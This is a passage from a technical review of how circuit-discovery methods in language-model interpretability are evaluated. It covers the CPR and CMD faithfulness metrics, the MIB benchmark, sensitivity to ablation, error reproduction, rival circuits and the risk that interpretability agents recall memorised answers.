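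The explanation is plausible but incomplete. If every gradient were small by the same factor, EAP's ranking would stay the same, so the gradients must be much smaller for some edges than for others. Saturated components would cause this, and that would fit EAP-IG's good result, since EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points. The choice of measure may also contribute. On classification tasks, the researchers used the KL divergence for ACDC and subnetwork probing but the cross-entropy loss for EAP and EAP-IG, and the gradient of that loss is close to zero whenever a model is nearly certain of the right answer. Training a second set of models to a looser standard would help separate these causes.

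ACDC didn't do best on every model. On one that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, every method except plain EAP beat it. Gupta and colleagues leave explaining this to future work.

### Scoring without a key

Conmy and colleagues also tried a comparison that doesn't require knowing the correct circuit. They ran the methods at many settings on a two-layer model that continues repeated text, and plotted each circuit's KL divergence from the full model against its number of edges. A good method gets a low divergence with few edges. Above 20 edges, ACDC had a slight advantage.

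Conmy and colleagues ran the same methods on models with scrambled weights as a control, since these models have no circuit for the task. Subnetwork probing and HISP could still improve their scores on these models with zero ablation, and subnetwork probing could also do so to some extent with counterfactual activations. The researchers take this as a sign that the two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

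A plot like this lets readers compare methods by eye, but a benchmark needs a numerical score. The faithfulness of a single circuit is unsuitable because it depends on the size chosen for that circuit. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at many sizes and summarise the whole curve.

### CPR and CMD

They use two summaries because researchers have used the word "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some want the components that help a model do a task. Others want everything that affects the behaviour, including heads that work against the right answer. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) serves the first goal, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) serves the second:

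CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here k is the circuit's size as a share of the model's edges, f(k) is its faithfulness, and both integrals run from 0 to 1. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and the line f(k) = 1, and 0 is best.

Nobody can run a circuit at every size, so Mueller and colleagues use ten: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. Between neighbouring sizes they apply the trapezoidal rule, which multiplies the average of the two values by the distance between the sizes. Four sizes are enough for an example (the numbers are invented):

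| Size k | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness f | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Distance from 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The averages of neighbouring f values are 0.4, 1.0 and 1.1, and the averages of neighbouring distances are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. So

CPR = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.99

CMD = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.19

A CPR of 0.99 makes the circuits look almost identical to the full model. In fact the small ones fall short of it and the one with half the edges overshoots it, and the two errors nearly cancel. CMD counts both as errors. Suppose the circuit at 50% had matched the model exactly, with an f of 1. CMD would improve to 0.10, but CPR would drop to 0.90, so by that measure the closer match is worse. (The CMD of 0.19 is itself slightly too high. A straight line from 0.8 to 1.2 crosses 1 on the way, and the exact area would be 0.15.)

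CPR has no upper limit. On IOI in Gemma-2 2B, Mueller and colleagues report a CPR of 3.20 for EAP-IG-inputs and a nearly perfect CMD of 0.04. These values can't come from the same circuits, because if f averages 3.2, its average distance from 1 is at least 2.2. Both sets of circuits are built from the same method's scores, but the CPR set uses the most helpful edges and the CMD set uses the edges with the largest effects. A method that does well on both metrics has produced scores that are useful for both purposes, but none of its circuits has both properties.

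Vaidyanathan and colleagues object that both summaries give too little weight to small circuits, which are the ones researchers usually want. Every percentage point of size has equal weight, so going from 1% to 2% of the edges counts as much as going from 50% to 51%, where almost any ranking has already recovered the behaviour. With the ten sizes above, the steps from 20% to 50% and from 50% to 100% carry 80% of the weight. Suppose one method recovers the full behaviour with 1% of the edges and another needs 10%, and each recovers nothing at the next smaller size. In GPT-2 small, the first method would need about 325 edges and the second about 3,250, but their CPRs would be 0.99 and 0.925.

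The same weighting gives useless methods some credit. A method whose circuits recover nothing at any size up to 50% still has a CPR of 0.25, because the trapezoidal rule connects 0 at 50% to 1 at 100% with a straight line. Random circuits in GPT-2 small have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75 on IOI.

As an alternative, Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose the circuit recognition score, which computes the area with circuit size on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 1% to 10% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. They compare two faithfulness curves for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, one that rises early and one that rises late and overshoots. The late curve scores better on CPR, as expected, and also on CMD, despite CMD's penalty for overshooting. The early curve scores better only on the logarithmic score. Which score is better depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a circuit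 small enough to study by hand should care more about the first few hundred edges than about the second half of the model.

### Comparing the sizes of different kinds of circuit

A curve over circuit size requires a common unit, because some methods return edges, some return whole nodes, and some return single dimensions of a node's output vector. Mueller and colleagues use a weighted edge count. A whole node counts as all its outgoing edges, and part of a node counts as the same fraction of them:

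size = Σ (dimensions of the sender kept / all dimensions of the sender)

with one term for each edge in the circuit. They then divide by the number of edges in the model.

Including a whole node therefore adds many edges to a circuit's size. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, or 1.3% of the total, so a circuit with even one such head would exceed the four smallest size limits. If the circuit kept only 192 of the 768 dimensions in that head's output, each edge would count as a quarter and the total would be about 102. Mueller and colleagues ran the node version of attribution patching on single dimensions because several of the circuits would have been empty with whole nodes. The rule is a convention, and it puts node methods at a disadvantage because it counts every edge that leaves a node, whether or not the model uses that edge for the task.

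### MIB's circuit track

MIB combines these scores with fixed tasks, prompts and models, so that two teams can compare methods without repeating each other's experiments. Its circuit track has four tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | What the counterfactual changes | Private test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Give the name that occurs once | A third name replaces the repeated one | 1,000 |
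| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | The numbers | 1,000 for each operation |
| Multiple choice | Pick the letter of a colour stated in the question | The letters or the order of the answers | 50 |
| ARC | Pick the letter of the answer to a school science question | The letters or the order of the answers | 1,188 easy, 586 harder |

Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had already studied them extensively. They added the other two tasks, which were less studied, because they worried that methods tuned on the same few tasks might improve only on those tasks. They also broadened the familiar tasks by drawing IOI prompts from 43 templates instead of the original 15 and asking arithmetic questions in six forms, such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" and a plain equation.

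Companies and researchers use ARC (the AI2 Reasoning Challenge) to test language models, so it is a step towards realistic behaviour, but a smaller one than it appears because its counterfactuals change only the position or letter of the right answer. For a question about how a tiger gets its stripes, the counterfactual moves the right answer, "from its parents", from D to B, or gives it another letter. Components that recall the biology have much the same work to do on both prompts, so patching them should have little effect. A circuit found this way would mostly explain how the model turns a choice into a letter. Mueller and colleagues left out counterfactuals that change the content because ARC questions share no common template.

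The track covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, but not every model is tested on every task. GPT-2 small, for example, can't answer the science questions. Gemma and Qwen split numbers into single digits, so they aren't tested on arithmetic. That leaves 11 combinations of model and task. As a baseline, Mueller and colleagues give every edge a random score between −1 and 1, build circuits from these scores, and average the results over three repetitions. They also report AUROC on one small model with a known IOI circuit. On that model a random ranking got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so a gap of a few hundredths between two methods doesn't mean much.

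To enter a method, a team does the following:

1. Find circuits on the public training prompts and tune the method on a separate validation set.
2. Check progress on the public test prompts.
3. Upload either nine circuits, from 0.1% to 50% of the edges, or one file with a score for every edge or node, from which the organisers build the nine circuits.
4. Wait for the organisers to run the circuits on private test prompts and post the scores on a public leaderboard.

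The private prompts keep teams from tuning a method to the exact test questions, and in IOI they also contain new names and objects. Teams can still tune to the tasks and models, which are the same in every split. The private set for multiple choice has only 50 prompts, so a few unusual ones could change the order of two methods with similar scores.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a competition that used this procedure, with three teams entering eight methods in the circuit track. One entry shows how much can depend on how edges are selected once they have scores. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, started from EAP-IG's scores and changed only the selection. They computed the scores on many resamples of the training prompts and dropped edges whose effect changed sign between resamples.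 They then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the most helpful edges and the rest with the edges that had the largest effects in either direction, a compromise between what CPR and CMD each favour. The entry did especially well on CMD, while another team's combination of several methods did best on CPR.

Other researchers have used the track outside the competition. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests the attribution method RelP on MIB's Llama tasks, and notes that heads and MLP layers are much coarser than the units in its other experiments.

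Arad and colleagues report faithfulness scores (CPR and CMD) for the best entries, but no AUROC on the model with the known circuit. The competition therefore shows that the new methods return circuits that score better on faithfulness, but not whether they also find more of the right edges.

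## Checking whether a high score reflects the model's mechanism

A circuit may score well because it contains the components the model uses, or only because it works well with one kind of ablation on one set of prompts. Researchers can partly distinguish these explanations by checking whether the score holds when they change the ablation, the output measure or the prompts. They can also examine the model's mistakes and search for other circuits that score just as well.

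### Changing the ablation and the measure

In 2024, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders showed that a circuit's faithfulness depends heavily on how the experimenter ablates everything outside it. For example, in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues measured the faithfulness of the hand-found IOI circuit as 0.956 with mean ablation, but only 0.644 when the replacement activations came from other prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders also warned that a good average can hide prompts on which the circuit and the model disagree.

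Shifts like this would matter less if the better of two circuits always scored higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026). They ran ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and a version of subnetwork probing that masks edges on 14 tasks, 30 times each. Four of the tasks use ordinary trained models (IOI, greater-than, docstrings and completing acronyms), and the other ten come from InterpBench. They made every circuit the same size as the task's reference or known circuit, so that no circuit could score higher just by being larger.

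They then compared pairs of circuits from the same method and task on faithfulness, measured here as KL divergence from the full model, and on agreement, the share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. For greater-than, they counted any valid year. Suppose circuit A agrees with the model on 97% of prompts and circuit B on 95%, but B has the lower KL divergence. Anyone choosing by faithfulness would pick B and lose two percentage points of agreement. The table shows how often this happened on the four ordinary tasks, with the average loss in brackets. They always measured agreement using activations from other prompts as replacements, and varied only the ablation used for the faithfulness score.

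| Method | Activations from other prompts | Average activations | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82 points) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

Choosing at random would be wrong about half the time, so faithfulness is a useful guide in the first column but a poor one in the last. Most of the errors in the first column are also small. Agreement is averaged over 100 prompts with three replacement prompts each, so on a task with a one-token answer each of the 300 results counts for a third of a point, and ACDC's average loss of 0.87 points is fewer than three results. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference for these counts, so the counts include pairs whose order could easily reverse on another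 100 prompts.

Some losses are much larger. A separate experiment used circuits made by swapping random parts of the reference circuits for parts outside them. On greater-than with zero ablation, the worse of two such circuits was scored as more faithful 53.4% of the time, and the average loss was more than 25 points. Changing the output measure doesn't solve the problem. When the ablation used activations from other prompts, the worse circuit was scored as more faithful in 16.4% of pairs with the logit difference, 17.6% with the probability difference and 18.0% with KL divergence.

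Geng and colleagues attribute these wrong rankings to a side effect of ablation. Components inside a circuit normally also read from components outside it. Ablation changes those inputs, so the circuit runs under conditions that never occur in the full model, and this disrupts some circuits more than others. To test the idea, they took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had ranked wrongly and restored the original activations on some of the ablated edges, using the same edges for both circuits. They tried up to 50 random selections of edges per pair. For 96 pairs, at least one selection gave the better circuit the higher score, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the edges was enough.

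This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. With 50 attempts per pair, some reversals are likely whatever the cause, although the check on new prompts rules out many chance reversals. Restored activations can also carry information the circuit could not have computed by itself, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge.

The larger difficulty is that agreement is also measured on an ablated model, and a circuit can give the model's answers without containing its mechanism. In the study's InterpBench results, the known circuits agreed with their models on 97.3% to 100% of answers, but EAP-IG's circuits of the same size averaged higher agreement on nine of the ten tasks and tied on the tenth. Either the known circuits are incomplete or a circuit with the wrong edges can score higher than the right one on this measure. The study therefore shows that two measures of behaviour can rank circuits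 differently, but it doesn't show which circuit is closer to the true mechanism.

### Comparing the mistakes

Overall agreement mostly reflects the prompts that the model gets right. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with it 99.1% of the time without reproducing a single error. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated agreement separately for the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. These are their IOI results with mean ablation:

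| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The test allows only two answers, so whenever a circuit does not reproduce one of the model's errors, it outputs the correct name. EAP-IG's circuit reproduces the most errors, but it contains a fifth of the model's edges.

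All three automated methods searched for circuits that match the model's full output, including its errors, so the aim of the search doesn't explain the gap. Part of the gap arises because errors are rare. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in ACDC's search, the share of errors reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on the right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

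Errors also tend to have narrow margins, so a small disturbance can reverse them. On the harder ARC science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges of Llama-3.1 8B reproduced 80.0% of the right answers and 54.9% of the errors. But it reproduced only 46.7% of the right answers with margins as narrow as those of the errors, so the difference in margin fully explains that gap. On IOI, a gap remained for every circuit after the same adjustment for margin. On docstrings, EAP-IG's circuit had no such gap with mean ablation, reproducing 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the right answers.

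Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair the hand-found IOI circuit. They chose step by step from 3,574 possible additions, each a single head at a single token position. The search rewarded additions that reproduced the model's errors and penalised extra size and the loss of right answers. It made 63 additions to the original 26 heads. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the right answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%.

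That fall of 0.41 points is larger than it looks, because right answers are more than 100 times as common as errors. The repaired circuit reproduced 137 more errors but 106 fewer right answers, a net gain of 31 prompts out of 26,000, so overall agreement would barely change. The choice of additions did matter, though. Random additions with the same structure reproduced only 17.3% to 41.3% of the errors, and shifting the original circuit's output towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%.

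Much of what the original circuit lacked concerns the object in the sentence. In a prompt that ends "gave a bone to", some of the added heads pick up information about "bone". This changes the output of the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer later heads away from the repeated name. When the researchers replaced that information with what the same heads would have picked up from "snack", the circuit chose the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. Holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed undid 68 of these corrections. Other added parts, in the first layer, change how the right name is represented before the name movers attend to it. The 2022 account of the circuit mentions neither effect.

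Whether a circuit should include such effects depends on its purpose. An explanation of how GPT-2 small usually finds the right name can leave out the effect of the word "bone" on a few prompts. But a circuit that answers those prompts correctly can't explain why the model got them wrong, so anyone using a circuit to diagnose failures should check that it reproduces them.

### Changing the prompts

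Discovery methods usually average their scores over all prompts, which assumes that the model handles every prompt the same way. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), Rai, Geva and Yao deliberately broke this assumption by giving EAP-IG a dataset that was half addition ("10 + 50 =") and half questions about which object is in which box. They then tested the resulting circuit on each task. All the circuits below contain 5% of the edges of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

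| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone, and its scores don't show that it combines two mechanisms. The combination is visible in its edges, of which 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither.

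The same thing could happen unnoticed within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example IOI with three people instead of two, or with letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on comparable variants of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than the sampling noise. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In the worst case they describe, a circuit for questions about the first object listed scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

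Only the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction are strong evidence for separate mechanisms. A circuit that transfers in only one direction may contain what the other variant needs plus something more. The totals are also weak evidence about tasks in general, because 101 of the 136 pairs come from the box task. For IOI, 3 of 21 pairs transferred in both directions and 4 in neither, while all nine pairs for completing repeated sequences transferred in both.

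As a remedy, Rai and colleagues group prompts with similar edge scores before the search and find one circuit per group. For the seven clearest pairs, the groups largely kept the two variants apart. The groups' circuits showed a clear division in four of the seven, compared with two with random grouping. For the remaining pairs, the method did not consistently give a clearer division than random grouping.

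Different prompts can also produce different circuits even when the mechanism is the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only how common the words were. In their task, the model sees five words, then a target word, then ten distracting words, then the first five words again, and has to repeat the target. They ran ACDC on five language models from the open Pythia family, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they did three runs at each of four levels of word frequency and three on a mixture, which gave 75 circuits.

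The models don't seem to have specialised circuits for rare and common words, although the circuits ACDC found differed somewhat between frequency levels. Circuits for rare words were larger in the four bigger models, and two circuits for the same level overlapped slightly more than two for different levels. But edges that ACDC had selected for only one level improved accuracy on the other levels by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In the four bigger models, the edges selected for at least three of the five sets of words recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

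One-way transfer occurred here too. In the largest model, rare-word circuits were 92.1% accurate on common words, while common-word circuits were 71.7% accurate on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Size can't explain the one-way results of Rai and colleagues, who kept all their circuits the same size. Still, the rare-word example shows that a circuit can transfer poorly without any difference in mechanism.

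To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determines whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21 (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit), compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on the same rule. Edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in tiny models where the separation is clean.

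They also found a fault in a common way of running circuits. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, instead of only the edges the method selected. For the edges common to all five sets of words, this raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. It can also make a circuit far larger. When Geng and colleagues converted InterpBench's circuits to this form, one grew from 30 listed edges to 587.

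### Looking for rival circuits

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues searched directly for circuits that do the same task with different edges. They found one IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by training a mask over the edges, then trained a second mask with an extra penalty on every edge in the first circuit. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both rank the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Twenty circuits found this way had only 11 edges in common.

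A search can also produce competing circuits without a penalty. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI several times with the same threshold, changing only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. The circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges were in all of them.

Rival circuits were easier to find in the main experiment partly because a circuit only had to rank the right name above the wrong one, whatever it did to the rest of the output. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with a similar goal, the two least similar IOI circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When the circuits had to match the model's full output, the lowest overlap was 34%. On the docstring task, the lowest overlap rose from 10.9% to 34.4%. Much of the variety therefore comes from the loose goal, though circuits that overlap by only 34% are still far from identical.

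The other is zero ablation, which lets a search build a circuit that works only because everything outside it is set to zero. Conmy and colleagues' test on scrambled models had already pointed to this risk, and an extreme circuit from Chen and colleagues' study may be an example. It has only three edges, from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to head 10.7, and from that head to the output, yet it chooses the right IOI name 86.7% of the time. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. In this circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it probably attends to all positions equally. It would then lower "John" twice and "Mary" once, which gives the right answer through a mechanism the full model doesn't need.

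The edges matter somewhat in the full model, because deleting any two of them lowered accuracy to about 31%, although deleting any one left it above 99%. But those deletions also used zero ablation, which can itself impair the model.

Claims that two circuits are similar need the same scrutiny. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), Sheng and Fu compared circuits from two separately trained models, one ordinary and one with 75% of its weights set to zero. Both models predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit had an overlap of 0.67, which suggests a shared mechanism, but this score depended on how ties were broken. Many heads had the same number of connections, and the program took tied heads in numerical order in both models. Breaking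 ties at random instead reduced the overlap to 0.03 for the same circuits. Groups of connections overlapped by 0.16, about what Sheng and Fu expected by chance.

### Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can contain several distinct mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal use. On this view, each discovered circuit is one of those mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue instead that their own circuits reflect a single computation, which different sets of edges can carry out, and that a discovery method returns one of these sets largely by chance.

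The disagreement is partly about what "mechanism" means. Two circuits with different edges are different mechanisms if a mechanism is a set of edges, but they may be the same one if it is a series of computational steps. The evidence also differs. Chen and colleagues compare which edges and layers their circuits use, while Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested what their circuits do. Besides the transfer tests, they replaced the model's activation at the last position with one from a prompt with a different word frequency. At the best layer, the four bigger models then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when the two prompts had the same frequency. This is good evidence for a single computation, though the task is simple copying, where nobody would expect more than one.

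Chen and colleagues' results also leave some doubt about whether their two IOI circuits operate side by side. With the first circuit removed, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. The second circuit must therefore depend either on the 96 edges it shares with the first or on the rest of the model being switched off. If it were a fully independent mechanism that works during normal use, the model should have done much better. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly say that their own results can't establish that a model has several independent pathways without targeted ablation of multiple circuits.

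Finding different edges in two circuits is therefore weak evidence that their mechanisms differ. The evidence is stronger if each circuit fails on the other's prompts, as in Rai and colleagues' seven pairs, and stronger still if ablating one group of components damages one behaviour but not the other, as in the two-rule models. However, low overlap is enough to refute a claim that a particular set of edges is the only circuit for a task.

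### Checking for memorised answers

Researchers have begun to use AI agents to explain circuits, and these agents may already have learned the published answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), by Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, describes an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The agent received the components of a circuit and had to work out what each one does, using activation patching, attention patterns and other standard tools. The researchers tested it on six circuits from earlier papers, including the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small. A second language model judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones.

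The agent seemed competitive with human experts. But Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised at least one of the tasks, and it could guess the answers to others from superficial cues. An agent that correctly calls head 9.9 a name mover may have discovered this by experiment or recalled it from the 2022 paper. Choosing its own experiments didn't clearly help the agent either. It used about 14 tool calls per component, yet a simpler version that received a fixed set of results and answered once did about as well.

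Some published answers are also questionable. An earlier study described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent could get a lower score for describing this head more accurately than the published answer does.

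The problem doesn't affect methods such as ACDC and EAP, which use only the model's activations and gradients. For agents, Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no published explanation. It relies on whether components with the same function can replace one another. Researchers could also test agents on newly trained semi-synthetic models whose circuits nobody has published.

### What to report about a circuit

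Zhang and colleagues, Bayat Makou and colleagues, and Sheng and Fu all give advice on reporting. Together with the other results, it suggests that a careful report of a circuit should include:

- the model, the prompt templates and the counterfactuals, with results on at least one variant of the task that played no part in the search
- the discovery method and every setting that could change its answer, including the threshold, the order of testing and the rule for ties
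- the number of edges, and whether the test kept only those edges or everything that leaves the selected components
- faithfulness at several sizes and under more than one ablation, next to random circuits of the same size
- agreement with the model on the prompts it gets right and, separately, on those it gets wrong, with the number of prompts in each group (if there are more than two possible answers, only the same wrong answer should count as agreement)
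- the results of at least three runs, and which edges appear in most of them
- for explanations written by an AI agent, a test on a circuit it can't have read about.

Repeated runs can take a lot of compute. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours for their 75 circuits, or nearly ten each, on models that are small by current standards. Most of the other items take little extra work, since they only require rerunning a finished circuit or recording choices the researcher has already made.

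The wording of the claim also matters. A report on the ACDC circuit that Zhang and colleagues tested could give the measured result instead of announcing "the IOI circuit": with all other edges set to their average activations, 402 edges reproduce 97.3% of GPT-2 small's right answers and 11.8% of its wrong ones on 15 families of IOI templates.

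## Checking whether results hold on larger models and harder tasks

Most of the checks described so far used GPT-2 small or toy models. Anyone who uses that evidence to choose a discovery method for a larger model or a less tidy task is assuming that the same method will be best in both settings. Mueller and colleagues provide the largest set of results for testing this assumption. They ran ten methods and variants on MIB's known-circuit model and, where they had enough compute, on 11 combinations of trained model and task.

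### A known circuit next to trained models

The table gives their IOI results for the known-circuit model and three of the four trained models. The known-circuit column shows AUROC, where higher is better, and the other columns show CMD, where 0 is best. Some methods are listed with different ablations, but these labels describe only how the method found its circuits. Mueller and colleagues always used counterfactual activations to score the circuits in the trained models.

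| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | – |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
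| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching on nodes, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching on nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |

If results on the known circuit predicted how well methods work on the trained models, CMD would rise from the top of the table to the bottom. It roughly does for Qwen, where the rank correlation between the AUROC and CMD orderings of the ten methods is about 0.65. For GPT-2 small, the correlation is about zero, or 0.35 without exact edge patching. Correlations over ten methods are imprecise, so the table is compatible with a moderate relationship, but choosing by AUROC alone could mean picking a method that works poorly on a trained model.

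For example, EAP with mean ablation has a higher AUROC than EAP-IG-inputs on the known-circuit model (0.78 against 0.71) but a far worse CMD on GPT-2 small (0.29 against 0.03). Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual methods to do better on CMD. These methods find circuits under nearly the same conditions that CMD uses to test them, and they isolate what differs between the paired prompts. AUROC is computed without ablation, so counterfactual methods don't benefit from similar test conditions there. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the different measures rather than the different models. A CMD score for the known-circuit model would help separate these two causes, but the table gives only its AUROC.

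Exact edge patching's results are harder to explain, because it has the best CMD on GPT-2 small but does worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few prompts because it is so slow. They also point out that it tests each edge with all the others intact, but add that uniform gradient sampling, which considers many edges at once, isn't the best method either. A shortage of prompts would explain a score near 0.5 better than the actual score of 0.28, which means the method ranked an edge outside the circuit above one inside it 72% of the time. Reversing the ranking would give a score of 0.72, about the same as EAP's, so it would be worth checking how the ranking treated edges with negative effects.

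Its result on GPT-2 small doesn't carry over to Qwen either. On the same task, exact edge patching gets 0.49 on Qwen, while EAP-IG-inputs gets 0.02.

The known-circuit column comes from a single model with six layers, four heads per layer and a residual stream of 64 dimensions, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small. One such model is enough to show that a method sometimes misses the right edges, but not which method is generally best at finding them. Seven methods score between 0.71 and 0.81, and the random ranking missed its expected value by 0.06. Results also differ between models of this kind. Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC clearly beat plain EAP but not EAP-IG on InterpBench's 16 main models. Plain EAP scores slightly higher than EAP-IG-inputs on MIB's model.

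Mueller and colleagues say that MIB increases their confidence in "real progress" in the field. Switching from EAP to EAP-IG-inputs does reduce CMD on IOI in Qwen from 0.15 to 0.02, but the only column that counts correct edges shows no such gain.

### From names to science questions

Based on the first table, EAP-IG-activations would be a natural choice, since it has the highest AUROC and is at or near the top in every other column. The next table gives CMD scores for it and other methods on all of MIB's tasks in Llama-3.1 8B. The table includes RelP, which uses one backward pass through a simplified, more nearly linear version of the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports its scores, averaged over three runs.

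| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC, easy | ARC, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching on nodes, integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
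| Information flow routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

On IOI and arithmetic, the best four methods have CMD scores within 0.01 of each other, so we can no longer use these tasks to rank them. Their scores differ more on the harder science questions, where EAP-IG-activations goes from 0.01 to 0.37, half the random score, while plain EAP reaches 0.18. The order of these two looks reliable, because they score 0.38 and 0.19 on the private test questions. Smaller gaps are less reliable, since plain EAP's score on the easy questions is 0.11 on the public test set and 0.20 on the private one.

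RelP's lead is one of those smaller gaps. It has the best score on the harder questions, but its average over the five tasks is 0.08, the same as plain EAP's. Its developers also tried more than one variant and reported the best.

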